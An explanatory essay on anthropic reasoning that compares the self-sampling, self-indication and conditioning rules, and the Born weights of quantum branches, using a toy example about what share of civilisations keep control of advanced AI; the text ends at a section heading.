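# How anthropic reasoning weighs histories that lead to advanced AI

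## What does it mean to ask how common histories like ours are?

Anthropic reasoning studies what observers can infer from evidence they could gather only because they exist. The term has nothing to do with the AI company Anthropic. Every observer looks back on a history that produced observers. In our case, the planet stayed habitable for billions of years, one line of animals became a technological civilisation, and that civilisation is now close to building advanced AI. Advanced AI here means AI that can outperform its makers in nearly all work, and so could displace them or spread through space. We have seen no sample of the histories that went otherwise, so it is hard to judge how common histories like ours are, and harder still to judge how many of them end well for the civilisation concerned.

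A catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish if smaller fish slip through the net. A finer net would fix that problem, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) is concerned with a bias that no better instrument can remove, which arises because someone has to exist to make the observation. He calls this an observation selection effect. For example, every one of a person's ancestors lived long enough to have a child, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that early death used to be rare.

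The book's opening chapter, *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, applies the idea to life on Earth. Perhaps intelligent life evolves on one Earth-like planet in ten, perhaps on one in a trillion. Either way, every intelligent species will find that it evolved on its own planet, so our having evolved here doesn't favour one figure over the other. Bostrom adds that this holds only if both hypotheses make it likely that intelligent life arises somewhere. Our existence does count against a hypothesis on which the whole cosmos would probably have had no intelligent life. He also imagines a pollster who telepathically asks every intelligent being in the universe whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They all say yes, and she learns nothing unless she also knows how many replied and how many planets there are. Some philosophers (Bostrom cites Hacking, Dowe and White) object that we have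 learned that life evolved on *this* planet, which is more probable if life evolves easily. Bostrom rejects that account of our evidence, but the disagreement is substantive.

The physicist Robert Dicke had already used a selection effect in 1961 to argue against Paul Dirac, who took a numerical match between the age of the universe and the strength of gravity as a sign that gravity weakens over time. Dicke answered that observers need heavy elements, which stars must make first, and stars that are still burning, so they will find the universe about as old as a typical star gets. At that age, conventional physics yields the match. The cosmologist Brandon Carter generalized this in a 1973 talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, arguing that whatever observers need to exist limits what they can expect to see. According to *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*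 (2021), he gave the talk at a celebration of Copernicus's 500th birthday and was complaining about people who took Copernicus too far. The philosopher John Leslie extended the idea from places and times to people. In 1989 he was the first to publish the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many humans will ever live. *The Doomsday Argument*, a later chapter of Bostrom's book, credits Carter with having the argument earlier but not publishing it. Bostrom then tried to build a general theory of how observers should reason about their own position. The idea of branches comes from work on quantum mechanics. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed taking the theory literally, so that when a measurement has two possible outcomes, both happen, in branches that no longer affect each other. Carter ended his talk by remarking how naturally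 Everett's idea fits with the anthropic principle.

### Worlds, observers and shares

People often confuse three questions: which world is actual, which observer we are or which branch we are in within that world, and what share of that world's branches or civilisations has a given outcome. The example below uses small numbers to distinguish them, and later sections use the same numbers.

A world here is a complete way reality might be, with all its galaxies and its whole past and future. Exactly one world is actual. Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, and nothing we know so far favours either. A civilisation is at "our stage" if it is close to building advanced AI. It "keeps control" if it builds advanced AI and still decides its own future.

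| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 10 | 900 |
| Civilisations that keep control | 9 | 9 |
| Share that keeps control | 90% | 1% |

Every civilisation in either world has the same number of observers at our stage.

Whether A or B is actual is a question of fact. A person who doesn't know the answer can still have a credence in each, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 is acting on a credence.

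Now suppose she learns that A is actual. She could also learn what becomes of all ten civilisations and still not know which of them is hers. This is called self-locating uncertainty, and it is ordinary. Someone who wakes in the dark and doesn't know whether it is two o'clock or five has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) includes an extreme version, due to the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further fact about the world could help him, because he already knows them all.

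The share of civilisations that keep control is a fact about a world and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In world A it is nine in ten, even if no one there has ever thought about it.

A sentence like "few civilisations keep control of advanced AI" can therefore be read in two ways. It might describe the share in a world known to be actual, or it might express a high credence that the actual world resembles B. Neither reading settles whether our own civilisation keeps control, since ours could be one of the nine in B that do. Adding the table's two columns gives 18 civilisations out of 910, or about 2%, but this isn't the share in any world in the example, because none contains 910 civilisations. Treating 2% as *our* chance requires an argument that the more crowded world deserves more credence. Such arguments exist, but they don't follow from the table alone.

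If history branches, as Everett proposed, it is harder to distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about one's place in it. For example, a neutron has an even chance of decaying in the next ten minutes or so. If history has a single track, someone who hasn't yet checked the detector doesn't know whether the actual world is one where the neutron decayed. If Everett was right, both outcomes occur in one world, on different branches, and she doesn't know which branch she is on. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026) concludes that almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are probably beliefs about where we are in a branching reality. Wallace advocates Everett's view and admits that it is controversial. Its terminology can also be confusing, because the "worlds" of the many-worlds interpretation are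 branches in the sense used here. Wallace compares them to Earth and Mars, which are parts of one reality but hardly affect one another.

### The share among histories like ours

The table counts each civilisation once, but there are other ways to count. A measure is a rule that fixes one way of counting by giving weights to branches, places or observers within a world. For example, a school with one class of 10 and one class of 50 has an average class size of 30 if each class counts once, and about 43 if each pupil counts once. Both averages are calculated correctly, but they use different measures.

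With a measure in hand, the central quantity is easy to write down. Let H be a body of evidence, for instance that one lives in a technological civilisation close to building advanced AI. Let F be some further feature of a history, for instance that the civilisation keeps control. Write w for the weight that the measure assigns. Then the quantity of interest is

**w(H and F) / w(H)**

or in words: of all the weight on histories containing observers with evidence H, the part that also has feature F. With equal weights it comes to 9/10 in world A and 9/900 in world B.

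"How common are histories like ours?" can also mean how large w(H) is compared with the weight of everything that might have happened instead. Take all the histories that begin with a young Earth-like planet and let their total weight be 1. Suppose that histories with H have weight 0.001 and that histories with both H and F have weight 0.0004. Histories like ours are then very rare, but the civilisation keeps control in 40% of them. If we start the count later, say from planets that already have animals, histories with H might make up a tenth of the total. The 40% stays the same as long as every history with H passes through that later starting point. A "branch share", the part of the total branch weight in which something happens, therefore means little unless its author states the starting point.

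Carter gave an early form of this ratio in his 1973 talk. He imagined an ensemble of universes with every combination of physical constants and picked out the "cognizable subset", the universes in which observers can exist. If all members of the subset have some feature, we should expect to see it. He added that if we can also define a probability measure on the ensemble, we can predict features that only "most" members have. In the notation above, "all" is a ratio of 1, and "most" is a ratio not far below 1. Much of the later difficulty has been in defining that measure.

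The example avoids some of this trouble by assuming that every civilisation has equally many observers at our stage, so counting civilisations and counting observers give the same shares. If instead the one civilisation in world A that loses control has a hundred times the population of each of the others, the share that keeps control is still 90% by civilisations but only 9 parts in 109, or about 8%, by observers. In a 2004 talk, *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter asked whether the weights should also depend on how long observers live and how much they know, so that a Dirac would count for more than a child who dies before learning to count. He thought that the rough applications made up to then didn't depend on the answer. Quantum branches can't simply be counted, because their number, Wallace argues, depends on how finely one describes them, so that a hundred at one scale may be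 ten thousand at another. Physicists use Born weights (the squared sizes of the branches' quantum amplitudes) instead.

H also involves a choice. In principle, it should include everything the observer knows, even what they ate for breakfast, because leaving out evidence can mislead. In practice, nobody could estimate the ratio for so detailed an H, so people use a short description and hope the omitted details have no bearing on F. That hope is reasonable for details like breakfast, but much less reasonable for how a civilisation is building its AI.

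People often confuse H with the reference class, which is the group from which a person treats herself as a random pick. A patient who asks how long "people like me" tend to live will get one answer for women of her age and another for women of her age who smoke. A farmer in the year 1500 might belong to our reference class even though he had never heard of a computer, because its members need not share our evidence. Carter described the choice of reference class as a compromise between two extremes. At one extreme, a person considers only the position she actually occupies and can infer nothing about the rest of the universe. At the other, she treats every region of space and time, inhabited or not, as equally likely to have been hers, and concludes that the universe looks much the same everywhere. Carter proposed spreading the probability evenly over all observers "sufficiently comparable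 with ourselves", including extraterrestrials with similar intellectual abilities. The astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that the question of what counts as an observer had been plaguing the entire field, and it still has no agreed answer.

### The chance that we keep control

To get from shares to a chance for our own civilisation, multiply the share in each world by the credence in that world and add:

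1/2 × 0.90 + 1/2 × 0.01 = 0.455

So the chance that we keep control is 45.5%. This assumes that within each world we are equally likely to be any of the civilisations at our stage, which seems fair when nothing in our evidence distinguishes them. It also assumes that being at our stage is no evidence about which world is actual, so both credences stay at 1/2. If p is the credence in world A, the chance that we keep control is 0.01 + 0.89p, which ranges from 1% to 90% depending on p.

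It is far from obvious that p should stay at 1/2. World B has ninety times as many observers in our position as world A. One could take our being in that position as evidence that B is the actual world. One could equally reply that both worlds contain such observers, so we should expect to find ourselves among them either way.

The usual rule for updating credences on evidence doesn't obviously settle the matter, because it was designed for facts that don't change, like the atomic number of lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon. At noon he has to give up that certainty, and the rule includes no way to do that. Philosophers broadly agree that beliefs about one's own position require some change or addition to the rule, and they have proposed several competing ones. The main candidates for how the existence of observers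 like us should affect the choice between worlds are the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the self-indication assumption (SIA), full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) and full indexical conditioning (FIC). The next section applies them to worlds A and B and shows how far each one moves the 45.5%.

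## How does the existence of observers with our history change the odds between worlds?

When we get new evidence, we multiply the odds between two worlds by the ratio of the evidence's probability in one to its probability in the other. If worlds A and B start at 1 to 1 and the evidence is three times as probable in A as in B, the odds become 3 to 1 and the credence in A rises to 3/4. SSA, SIA, FNC and FIC all use this rule, but they differ in how they calculate the probability of the evidence "I am an observer at our stage". In the two-world example, that difference changes the chance that we keep control by more than forty percentage points.

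As before, nine civilisations keep control in each world, out of 10 at our stage in A and 900 in B. If our credence in A is p, our chance of keeping control is 0.01 + 0.89p.

### SSA: a draw from the observers there are

Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if someone had drawn her at random from all the observers in her reference class. Let C be the number of observers in the class, and D the number of those who have her evidence. Then

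**SSA: probability of the evidence = D / C**

Suppose the class contains only observers at our stage. They all have the evidence, so D/C is 1 in both worlds, the credences stay at 1/2 and the chance of keeping control stays at 45.5%. The choice of class guarantees this result, because someone who compares herself only with others at our stage can't learn anything from being at our stage.

Suppose the class also includes every observer who lives after that point, and that a civilisation that keeps control has 1,000 times as many observers over its whole history as it has at our stage, while the others die out. If one civilisation's population at our stage is one unit, World A contains 9 × 1,000 + 1 = 9,001 units, of which 10 are at our stage, or 0.11%. World B contains 9 × 1,000 + 891 = 9,891 units, of which 900 are at our stage, or 9.1%. The odds move to about 82 to 1 for B, the credence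 in A falls to 1.2%, and the chance of keeping control is about 2.1%.

The doomsday argument works the same way. A long future makes early observers rare, so being early is evidence against one. But the 2.1% also depends on both worlds having nine successes. If 810 of the 900 civilisations in B kept control, observers at our stage would make up the same fraction of both worlds, and the odds would not change.

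Bostrom's main reason for using SSA is that it explains how scientific observations can be evidence in a very large universe. Suppose astronomers find that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang is nearly the same in every direction. In a large enough universe, faulty equipment or fraud would lead someone somewhere to report this result even if it were false. The fact that someone has reported it would therefore be no evidence that the radiation is uniform. SSA avoids this problem because most measurements are roughly right, so a randomly drawn observer's measurement probably is too.

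SSA also has some odd consequences. Ćirković quotes a thought experiment of Bostrom's in which a world government in the year 2100 expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance on the astronomical evidence. The government resolves that if a burst happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived. For a single burst and a factor of 1,000, with all humans as the reference class, living as early as 2100 is 1,000 times less probable if the burst happens. This lowers the odds of a burst from 9:1 to 9:1,000, and the credence from 90% to 0.9%. A promise to build colonies thus seems to prevent an astronomical event. Ćirković defends SSA by pointing out that no contradiction follows, since nobody can use the link to prevent its own cause. He also argues that such probabilities express our ignorance, not physical chances. His defense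 shows that the result is consistent, but I suspect few readers would worry less about the bursts because of such a promise.

The reference class is a bigger difficulty. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how much depends on the choice of class. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. If the reference class is her own wakings, SSA gives her a credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes.

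Neal adds a Prince to the Sleeping Beauty problem. He sleeps in the same room as Beauty and wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he wakes, he sees that Beauty is awake. This had a 1/2 chance of happening if the coin landed heads and was certain if it landed tails, so by ordinary reasoning he puts the probability of heads at 1/3. Beauty knows everything he knows, yet she says 1/2. They can agree if both use a reference class containing his wakings and hers, but then the answer is 2/5. If the class is every waking by every human, the answer is very close to 1/3, even though the coin and the experiment are the same.

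Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, the credence someone starts with before seeing the evidence, which reasonable people can also disagree about. Neal replies that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a choice of class reflects at most an ethical judgement about who counts, which shouldn't change our beliefs about matters of fact. I think Neal is right, but his own example also limits the choice of class, because people with the same information should agree, and that rules out a class containing only Beauty.

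### SIA: more observers who could be you

The self-indication assumption favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them who could be you:

**SIA: new odds = old odds × (D in world A / D in world B)**

Neal derives this by first multiplying each world's prior by C, the size of its reference class. He then applies SSA, which multiplies the result by D/C, where D is the number of observers with your evidence. C cancels, leaving D, so the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result as long as the class includes everyone who might have had your evidence.

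In the example, D is 10 in A and 900 in B. The credence in B becomes 900/910, or 98.9%, and the chance of keeping control is 0.01 + 0.89 × 10/910, or 2.0%. The argument therefore gives the same result as the original table, 18 out of 910. This figure depends mainly on the ratio of 90 between the numbers at our stage. What happens to civilisations afterwards doesn't affect the odds between the worlds.

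Neal's story of the sailor's child makes a good case for SIA because it involves no amnesia or cosmology. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he will have one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you know all this but not which city comes first. What are the chances that you are his only child?

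If the coin landed heads, your mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child with the sailor. If it landed tails, she was certain to have one. Given that she did, the credence in heads should be 1/3. Your mother can work this out without any anthropic rule, because she would have existed either way. SIA gives the same answer, because tails produces two children who could be you and heads produces one. SSA, with the sailor's children as the reference class, gives 1/2. You would then disagree with your mother about a coin toss even though you both have the same information.

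SIA also handles the gamma-ray burst example. A burst would make an early position 1,000 times less probable, but it would also lead to 1,000 times as many humans, so the two factors cancel. The physicist Ken Olum, whom Ćirković quotes, considers it an advantage of SIA that the chance of an event, such as an asteroid strike, then doesn't depend on its consequences.

### The presumptuous philosopher

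Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but the universe contains about ten intelligent species on the first and about ten trillion on the second. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without any experiment, that the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Experiments could hardly change her mind, since the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is far greater than one in a trillion. For worlds A and B, the odds are only 90 to 1 in favour of B, and an experiment whose result was 99 times as probable in A would make them roughly even. But SIA sets no upper limit on such odds, and it would infinitely favour an infinite universe over a finite one.

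Neal replies that the story conflates two cases, one in which the theories differ in how *densely* observers occur and one in which they differ in how *large* the universe is.

For the first case he uses "companions", imaginary observers who exist whichever theory is true. Suppose worlds A and B both contain 1,000 habitable planets, and each planet has one hermit who has always lived there. The hermit on our planet watches a civilisation reach our stage. That had a 1% chance in world A and a 90% chance in world B, so the hermit favours B by 90 to 1. The hermit needs no anthropic rule to reach this conclusion, because A and B have the same number of hermits. We know what the hermit knows, so it would be strange for us to stay at even odds.

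Neal's own version uses a real theory, L. S. Marochnik's 1983 proposal that planets like Earth form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy, perhaps 1% to 10% of it. Suppose the zone is 1%. Under SIA, the odds are 100 to 1 against the theory before we know where the Sun is, and they return to even when we find that it lies in the zone. Under SSA, with all intelligent observers as the reference class, the odds start at even and end at 100 to 1 in favour of the theory. Neal's companions here are beings who live in the atmospheres of stars, and their reasoning supports SIA's answer. He compares the situation to finding a certain fish in an acidic lake. The find doesn't show that the fish avoids other lakes, because nobody has looked in them.

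Neal concedes that a defender of SSA can bring the two groups back into agreement by adding the star-beings to the reference class. But the answer then depends on how many star-beings there are. If there are a dozen per star, everyone should favor Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1, but if there are trillions, everyone should give it even odds. It is hard to see why the number of star-beings should bear on where planets form.

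This argument supports SIA in the first case but not in the second, where world B is ninety times bigger than A but no denser, with 90,000 habitable planets to A's 1,000. The hermit on our planet then sees something that had a 1% chance in either world, so it learns nothing about which world it is in. It could reach 90 to 1 only by applying SIA to its own existence, which is the point in dispute. The argument therefore gives the 2.0% figure independent support if world B is denser, but not if it is only larger. The original table doesn't specify which.

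Neal reports Olum's answer to the second case, which is to lower each theory's prior in proportion to the size of the universe it implies. This cancels the factor of a trillion that SIA adds. Neal calls this rather contrived, but he thinks it raises the right question, which is where anyone would get a prior about the size of the universe. Our hunches about where eels spawn rest on knowledge of other fish and of ocean currents, and ultimately on instincts that evolved in a world with fish. We have no comparable basis for preferring a small spherical universe to an enormous doughnut-shaped one. Neal concludes that the second case gives no clear reason to reject SIA, though I think it gives equally little reason to trust a factor of a trillion.

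SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Neal considers the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10^21 bacteria on Earth for every human, so if they were intelligent observers, a randomly drawn observer would almost certainly be a bacterium. Since we are human, SSA cuts the odds on the theory by a factor of 10^21, without any biological evidence. SIA first raises the odds by the same factor, so the two changes cancel and the question depends on biological evidence.

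Ćirković complains that SIA's supporters introduced it to cancel the doomsday argument, and that it remains ad hoc, with no compelling reason to accept it. Neal makes the same complaint about both SIA and SSA, and his own proposal is meant to work without either.

### FNC: does anyone have exactly your memories?

Full non-indexical conditioning requires a person to update on everything she remembers, down to the name of her kindergarten teacher, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". "Non-indexical" means that she leaves out the further claim that the someone is *her*. If a world contains N observers who might have had those memories, and each has a chance ε of having them, then

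**FNC: probability of the evidence = 1 − (1 − ε)^N**

This is one minus the chance that all N fail to match. When Nε is far below 1, it is almost exactly Nε, so the probability is proportional to the number of observers, as in SIA. World B gets 90 times the probability of world A, and the chance of keeping control is again 2.0%. In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), the physicist S. Jay Olson treats FNC and SIA as interchangeable for this reason, except for extremely simple observers who carry only a few bits of information.

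FNC is attractive because it needs no reference class or special assumption about observers, only the ordinary advice to use all the evidence. Neal illustrates how much the details of that evidence matter. Experimenters recruit between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely, and you are one of them. Each person tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that *some* subject got that sequence, 20 subjects come out about seven times as likely as one. The correct ratio is 20, because having 20 places makes your own recruitment 20 times as likely and your particular sequence is irrelevant. You get that ratio if you instead update on the fact that someone with your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding got the sequence.

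It only works while exact copies of you are rare. Keep the proportions of worlds A and B fixed, at 10 civilisations to 900, and let both worlds grow until they start to contain people with precisely your memories:

| Expected number of people with your memories in A | In B | Chance of at least one in A | In B | Chance that we keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.1% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
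| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.0% | 59.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5% | 99.99% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 90 | 63.2% | about 100% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 900 | 99.995% | about 100% | 45.5% |

By the last row, both worlds are practically certain to contain someone with your memories, so that person's existence no longer favors either one and the credences go back to 1/2. The 45.5% matches the figure SSA gave with the narrow class, but for a different reason, since here the evidence no longer changes the odds.

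Neal gives a rough lower limit on how large the universe would have to be to make a copy of you likely. If each of a brain's 10^11 neurons stores one bit of memory, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. Even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with ten billion people in each of ten billion generations, there would be only about 10^42 observers. The universe would therefore have to be some 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can see. Copies are not a problem for FNC in a universe that is vast but much smaller than this.

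But FNC fails if the universe is infinite, a possibility many cosmologists take seriously. Every possible set of memories then occurs somewhere, including memories of every possible wrong measurement, so the fact that someone has your laboratory results is no evidence about anything. Bostrom's worry about ordinary science applies again. Neal admits this and advises ignoring infinity for now, because he thinks the difference between an unimaginably large universe and an infinite one can hardly matter to questions about our own neighbourhood. That may be true, but it's a hope about how physics will turn out rather than part of FNC.

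FNC has a related fault that can arise even in a finite universe, if there may be copies of you. According to *Anthropics*, a post devoted to this point, a person who follows FNC can predict which way her credence will change. Suppose the universe contains either one of you or 1,000 identical copies in separate rooms, with equal credence. Someone with your memories exists either way, so FNC leaves you at 1/2. Each copy then sees a random six-digit number. Whatever number you see, the probability that someone with your memories sees it is about 1,000 times as high if there are 1,000 copies. You will therefore become almost certain that there are 1,000. You could predict this before seeing the number, so you should have been almost certain already.

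Both problems have the same remedy. If someone with your memories is certain to exist in every world, the comparison has to use how often those memories occur, per galaxy or per unit of weight. Suppose A and B are both infinite, with 10 civilisations at our stage per billion galaxies in A and 900 in B. Using these densities instead of the counts restores the factor of 90 and the 2.0%. But this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from "use all your evidence", and it requires a measure.

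### FIC: existence, then selection

Full indexical conditioning puts back the claim that FNC leaves out. Neal mentions the idea in order to reject it, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, develop it into a method for questions about life in the universe. Their reasoner is called Alice. Her evidence has two parts: someone with exactly her memories exists, and out of everyone in the reference class, she is the one selected. The probability of both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

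**FIC: P(Alice exists and Alice is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists)**

The first factor comes from FNC and the second from SSA. If the class has M members, each with a tiny chance ε of being Alice, the first factor is εM and the second is 1/M. Their product is ε for any M above zero. If M is zero, there is no Alice and the product is zero. So when M is unknown, the probability of Alice's evidence is ε times the probability that the class has at least one observer.

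FIC is supposed to remove the bias towards populous worlds. Brewer and colleagues imagine N suitable planets, on each of which observers arise with an unknown chance q. Under FIC, Alice's existence has probability ε × (1 − (1 − q)^N), so it counts only against values of q well below 1/N, for which the universe would probably be empty. Under FNC, the probability is about Nqε, which keeps growing with q. If Alice starts with her credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude of q, FNC makes her 99.9% certain that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even if she has spent her whole life in a prison cell. Brewer and colleagues find this absurd, and it is a version of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

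If the reference class is observers at our stage, the factor is 10ε × 1/10 for world A and 900ε × 1/900 for world B. Both equal ε, so the chance of keeping control is 45.5%.

Neal leaves the second factor out because, he argues, your memories are normally enough to identify you, so "and it is me" adds nothing. It would add something only if each observer had an "essence" beyond their memories and somehow knew which essence was theirs. He sees no reason to believe in such essences. If they did exist, a world with more observers would presumably be more likely to contain yours, which leads back to SIA.

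Brewer and colleagues say they need neither essences nor a literal lottery. They picture a computer simulation in which beings may or may not arise. If any do, the program picks one at random and prints out its details, which are your data. Under FNC, it is as if you had searched the whole output for Alice. That search is more likely to succeed when the simulation contains more beings, whereas a random pick returns someone as long as any exist. Olson describes the same choice in terms of what would have happened if you didn't have your evidence. Under SSA, someone else's evidence would have been drawn, while under SIA, you would never have existed. I don't think the simulation settles which of these is right, since the random pick is built into it. In the sailor's child case, the correct alternative is plainly that you might never have existed. *Antropocentric Bias* criticizes the whole approach,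 arguing that anthropic sampling methods fail to connect with the selection effects that statisticians normally deal with.

FIC also inherits some of SSA's strange results, which Brewer and colleagues accept. If a catastrophe leaves Alice as the last human alive, she should take this as some evidence that few humans ever lived. Being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up most of the conscious population, and the single hypothesis that best fits Alice's data is that she is the only conscious being. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads the few people who get unusual data, and that a real last survivor would have plenty of better evidence about the past. Both points are fair and make the problem less serious in practice, but they don't make the inferences look more sensible.

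More ambitiously, they claim that the reference class stops mattering once it is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice is Welsh and wants to know what share of the United Kingdom's population is Welsh. The larger the Welsh share of her reference class, the more probable it is that she would be Welsh. Suppose she widens the class from the UK to the UK and North America together. The Welsh share of this larger class is the UK's share of it multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. The second factor is the one she wants to know, and it affects the probability of her evidence in the same way as before. They conclude that widening the class makes no difference, and that the problem only seemed to exist because people wrote their formulas in terms of population sizes instead of proportions.

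The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the UK's share of the larger class is independent of the Welsh share of the UK. If the two are linked, widening the class changes the answer. Brewer and colleagues write that such links are the norm in these problems, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes for later.

In worlds A and B the link is unavoidable, because each world fixes every proportion. The table below shows FIC applied with five classes, again counting in units of one civilisation's population at our stage. The existence factor is 10ε in A and 900ε in B for all five.

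| Who is in the class | Size in A | Size in B | Credence in A | Chance that we keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You alone | one person | one person | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Observers at our stage | 10 | 900 | 50% | 45.5% |
| Observers at our stage and everyone after them | 9,001 | 9,891 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| The same, plus a million units of earlier animals for each civilisation | 10,009,001 | 900,009,891 | 50% | 45.5% |
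| Our stage and after, plus a million units of unrelated observers in each world | 1,009,001 | 1,009,891 | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Brewer and colleagues point out that with a class of one, the selection factor disappears and FIC becomes FNC. They would probably also reject the class of observers at our stage, since a question about keeping control also concerns people who live after advanced AI. But the last two classes include all those people and many more, and they still give 45.5% and 2.0%, so enlarging the class doesn't make the answers converge. The answer depends on how the size of the class differs between the two worlds. If the class grows in proportion to the number of civilisations at our stage, the selection factor cancels the existence factor and the odds stay even. If it is about the same size in both worlds, nothing cancels the existence factor, and the full preference for the populous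 world returns. SSA gives the same figures as FIC in the last four rows, for the same reason.

The sailor's child helps to explain why the claim can look right. If the class contains only the sailor's children, FIC gives 1/2 for heads, which contradicts your mother. If it contains all of humanity, FIC agrees with her and gives almost exactly 1/3, because billions of other people exist however the coin falls and one more half-sibling hardly changes the total. Most everyday questions also involve a large population that is the same size under every answer. Questions about how many civilisations the universe contains may not, because the competing answers can imply different population sizes.

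## How are branches weighed in quantum mechanics?

FNC needs a measure once the universe is big enough to contain copies of everyone, and quantum mechanics already has one, the Born weights. Physicists have used them for a century, whatever they believed about branches. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) acknowledges that the resulting predictions have matched experiment, in some cases to 13 decimal places. The dispute is over whether an observer in a branching world can use the same weights to work out what to expect.

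### How a branch forms

Quantum mechanics describes a carbon atom by a quantum state, which assigns a number called an amplitude to every position the atom might have. When someone fires carbon atoms at a barrier with two slits, the amplitudes for the two routes add up at the screen behind it. Amplitudes can have opposite signs, so in some places they cancel, and fewer atoms arrive there with both slits open than with one. This effect, called interference, couldn't happen if the amplitudes merely expressed our ignorance of which slit each atom used, because then opening a second slit could only add arrivals.

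Suppose a detector checks whether an atom is in the left or right half of a box, and kills a cat if it finds the atom on the left. An observer who then looks at the cat sees a dead cat if the atom was on the left and a living one if it was on the right. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, acts on each part of a combination separately. So if the atom starts in a combination of left and right, the result is a combination of an observer who sees a dead cat and an observer who sees a living one, and neither sees a mixture of the two.

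Air molecules and light bounce off the cat differently depending on its condition, and spread countless records of that condition. The two parts could interfere again only if someone made all those records match again, which is practically impossible. This loss of interference is called decoherence. From then on, each part develops as if the other didn't exist. Everett proposed accepting both as real branches.

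Branching can happen outside a laboratory. Wallace gives the example of a cosmic ray that both does and doesn't strike a strand of DNA, so that a cell both does and doesn't mutate. If he is right, evolution has branched throughout its history, and our own past is one of very many histories.

Wallace's main argument for accepting the tree of branches is that the alternatives are unfinished. Some theories add particles with definite positions, and others add a physical process, called collapse, that removes all but one branch. These theories reproduce quantum predictions for slow-moving particles without electromagnetic radiation. But most confirmed predictions depend on quantum field theory, and according to Wallace nobody has extended the alternatives to cover it. This argument is stronger than an appeal to simplicity, but it is provisional. Collapse theories predict small deviations that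 experiments might find in the coming decades, and Wallace allows that quantum mechanics could fail for very large objects.

### Ten measurements, counted and weighed

Suppose an experimenter performs a measurement ten times, and each time the possible results are A, with Born weight 0.9, and B, with Born weight 0.1. If each result makes one branch, there are 1,024 branches at the end, each with a different record of results.

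| Number of A results | Records | Share by count | Share by Born weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 0.15% |
| 4 or fewer | 386 | 37.7% | 0.015% |

The typical record has five As if all branches count equally. If they are counted by weight, it has nine, which is about what real laboratories get. Records with at least eight As make up only 5.5% of the branches but carry 93% of the weight.

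Another problem with counting branches is that the figure of 1,024 depends on how much detail the description includes. Suppose a lamp stays dark after A but flickers in one of 99 distinguishable patterns after B. If we include the lamp, a single measurement produces 100 branches, and 99 of them have result B. Including the air molecules would give another answer. Wallace sees no reason to expect even the ratios between branch numbers to converge as the description becomes finer.

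Born weights don't have this problem. B has an amplitude of about 0.316, and its weight is the square of that, 0.1. If its branch divides into two equal parts, each has an amplitude of about 0.224 and a weight of 0.05. The weights still add up to 0.1, but the amplitudes now add up to 0.447. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) credits Everett with a proof that if a measure on branches keeps the same total when they branch further, it must equal the Born weights.

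That makes Born weights the natural choice if we need a measure on branches, but it doesn't show that they are probabilities. Everett also proved that, as measurements continue, the total weight of branches with frequencies that don't match the Born rule shrinks towards zero. Mandolesi points out that we can ignore those branches only if low weight already means low probability, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

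### Why should weight guide belief?

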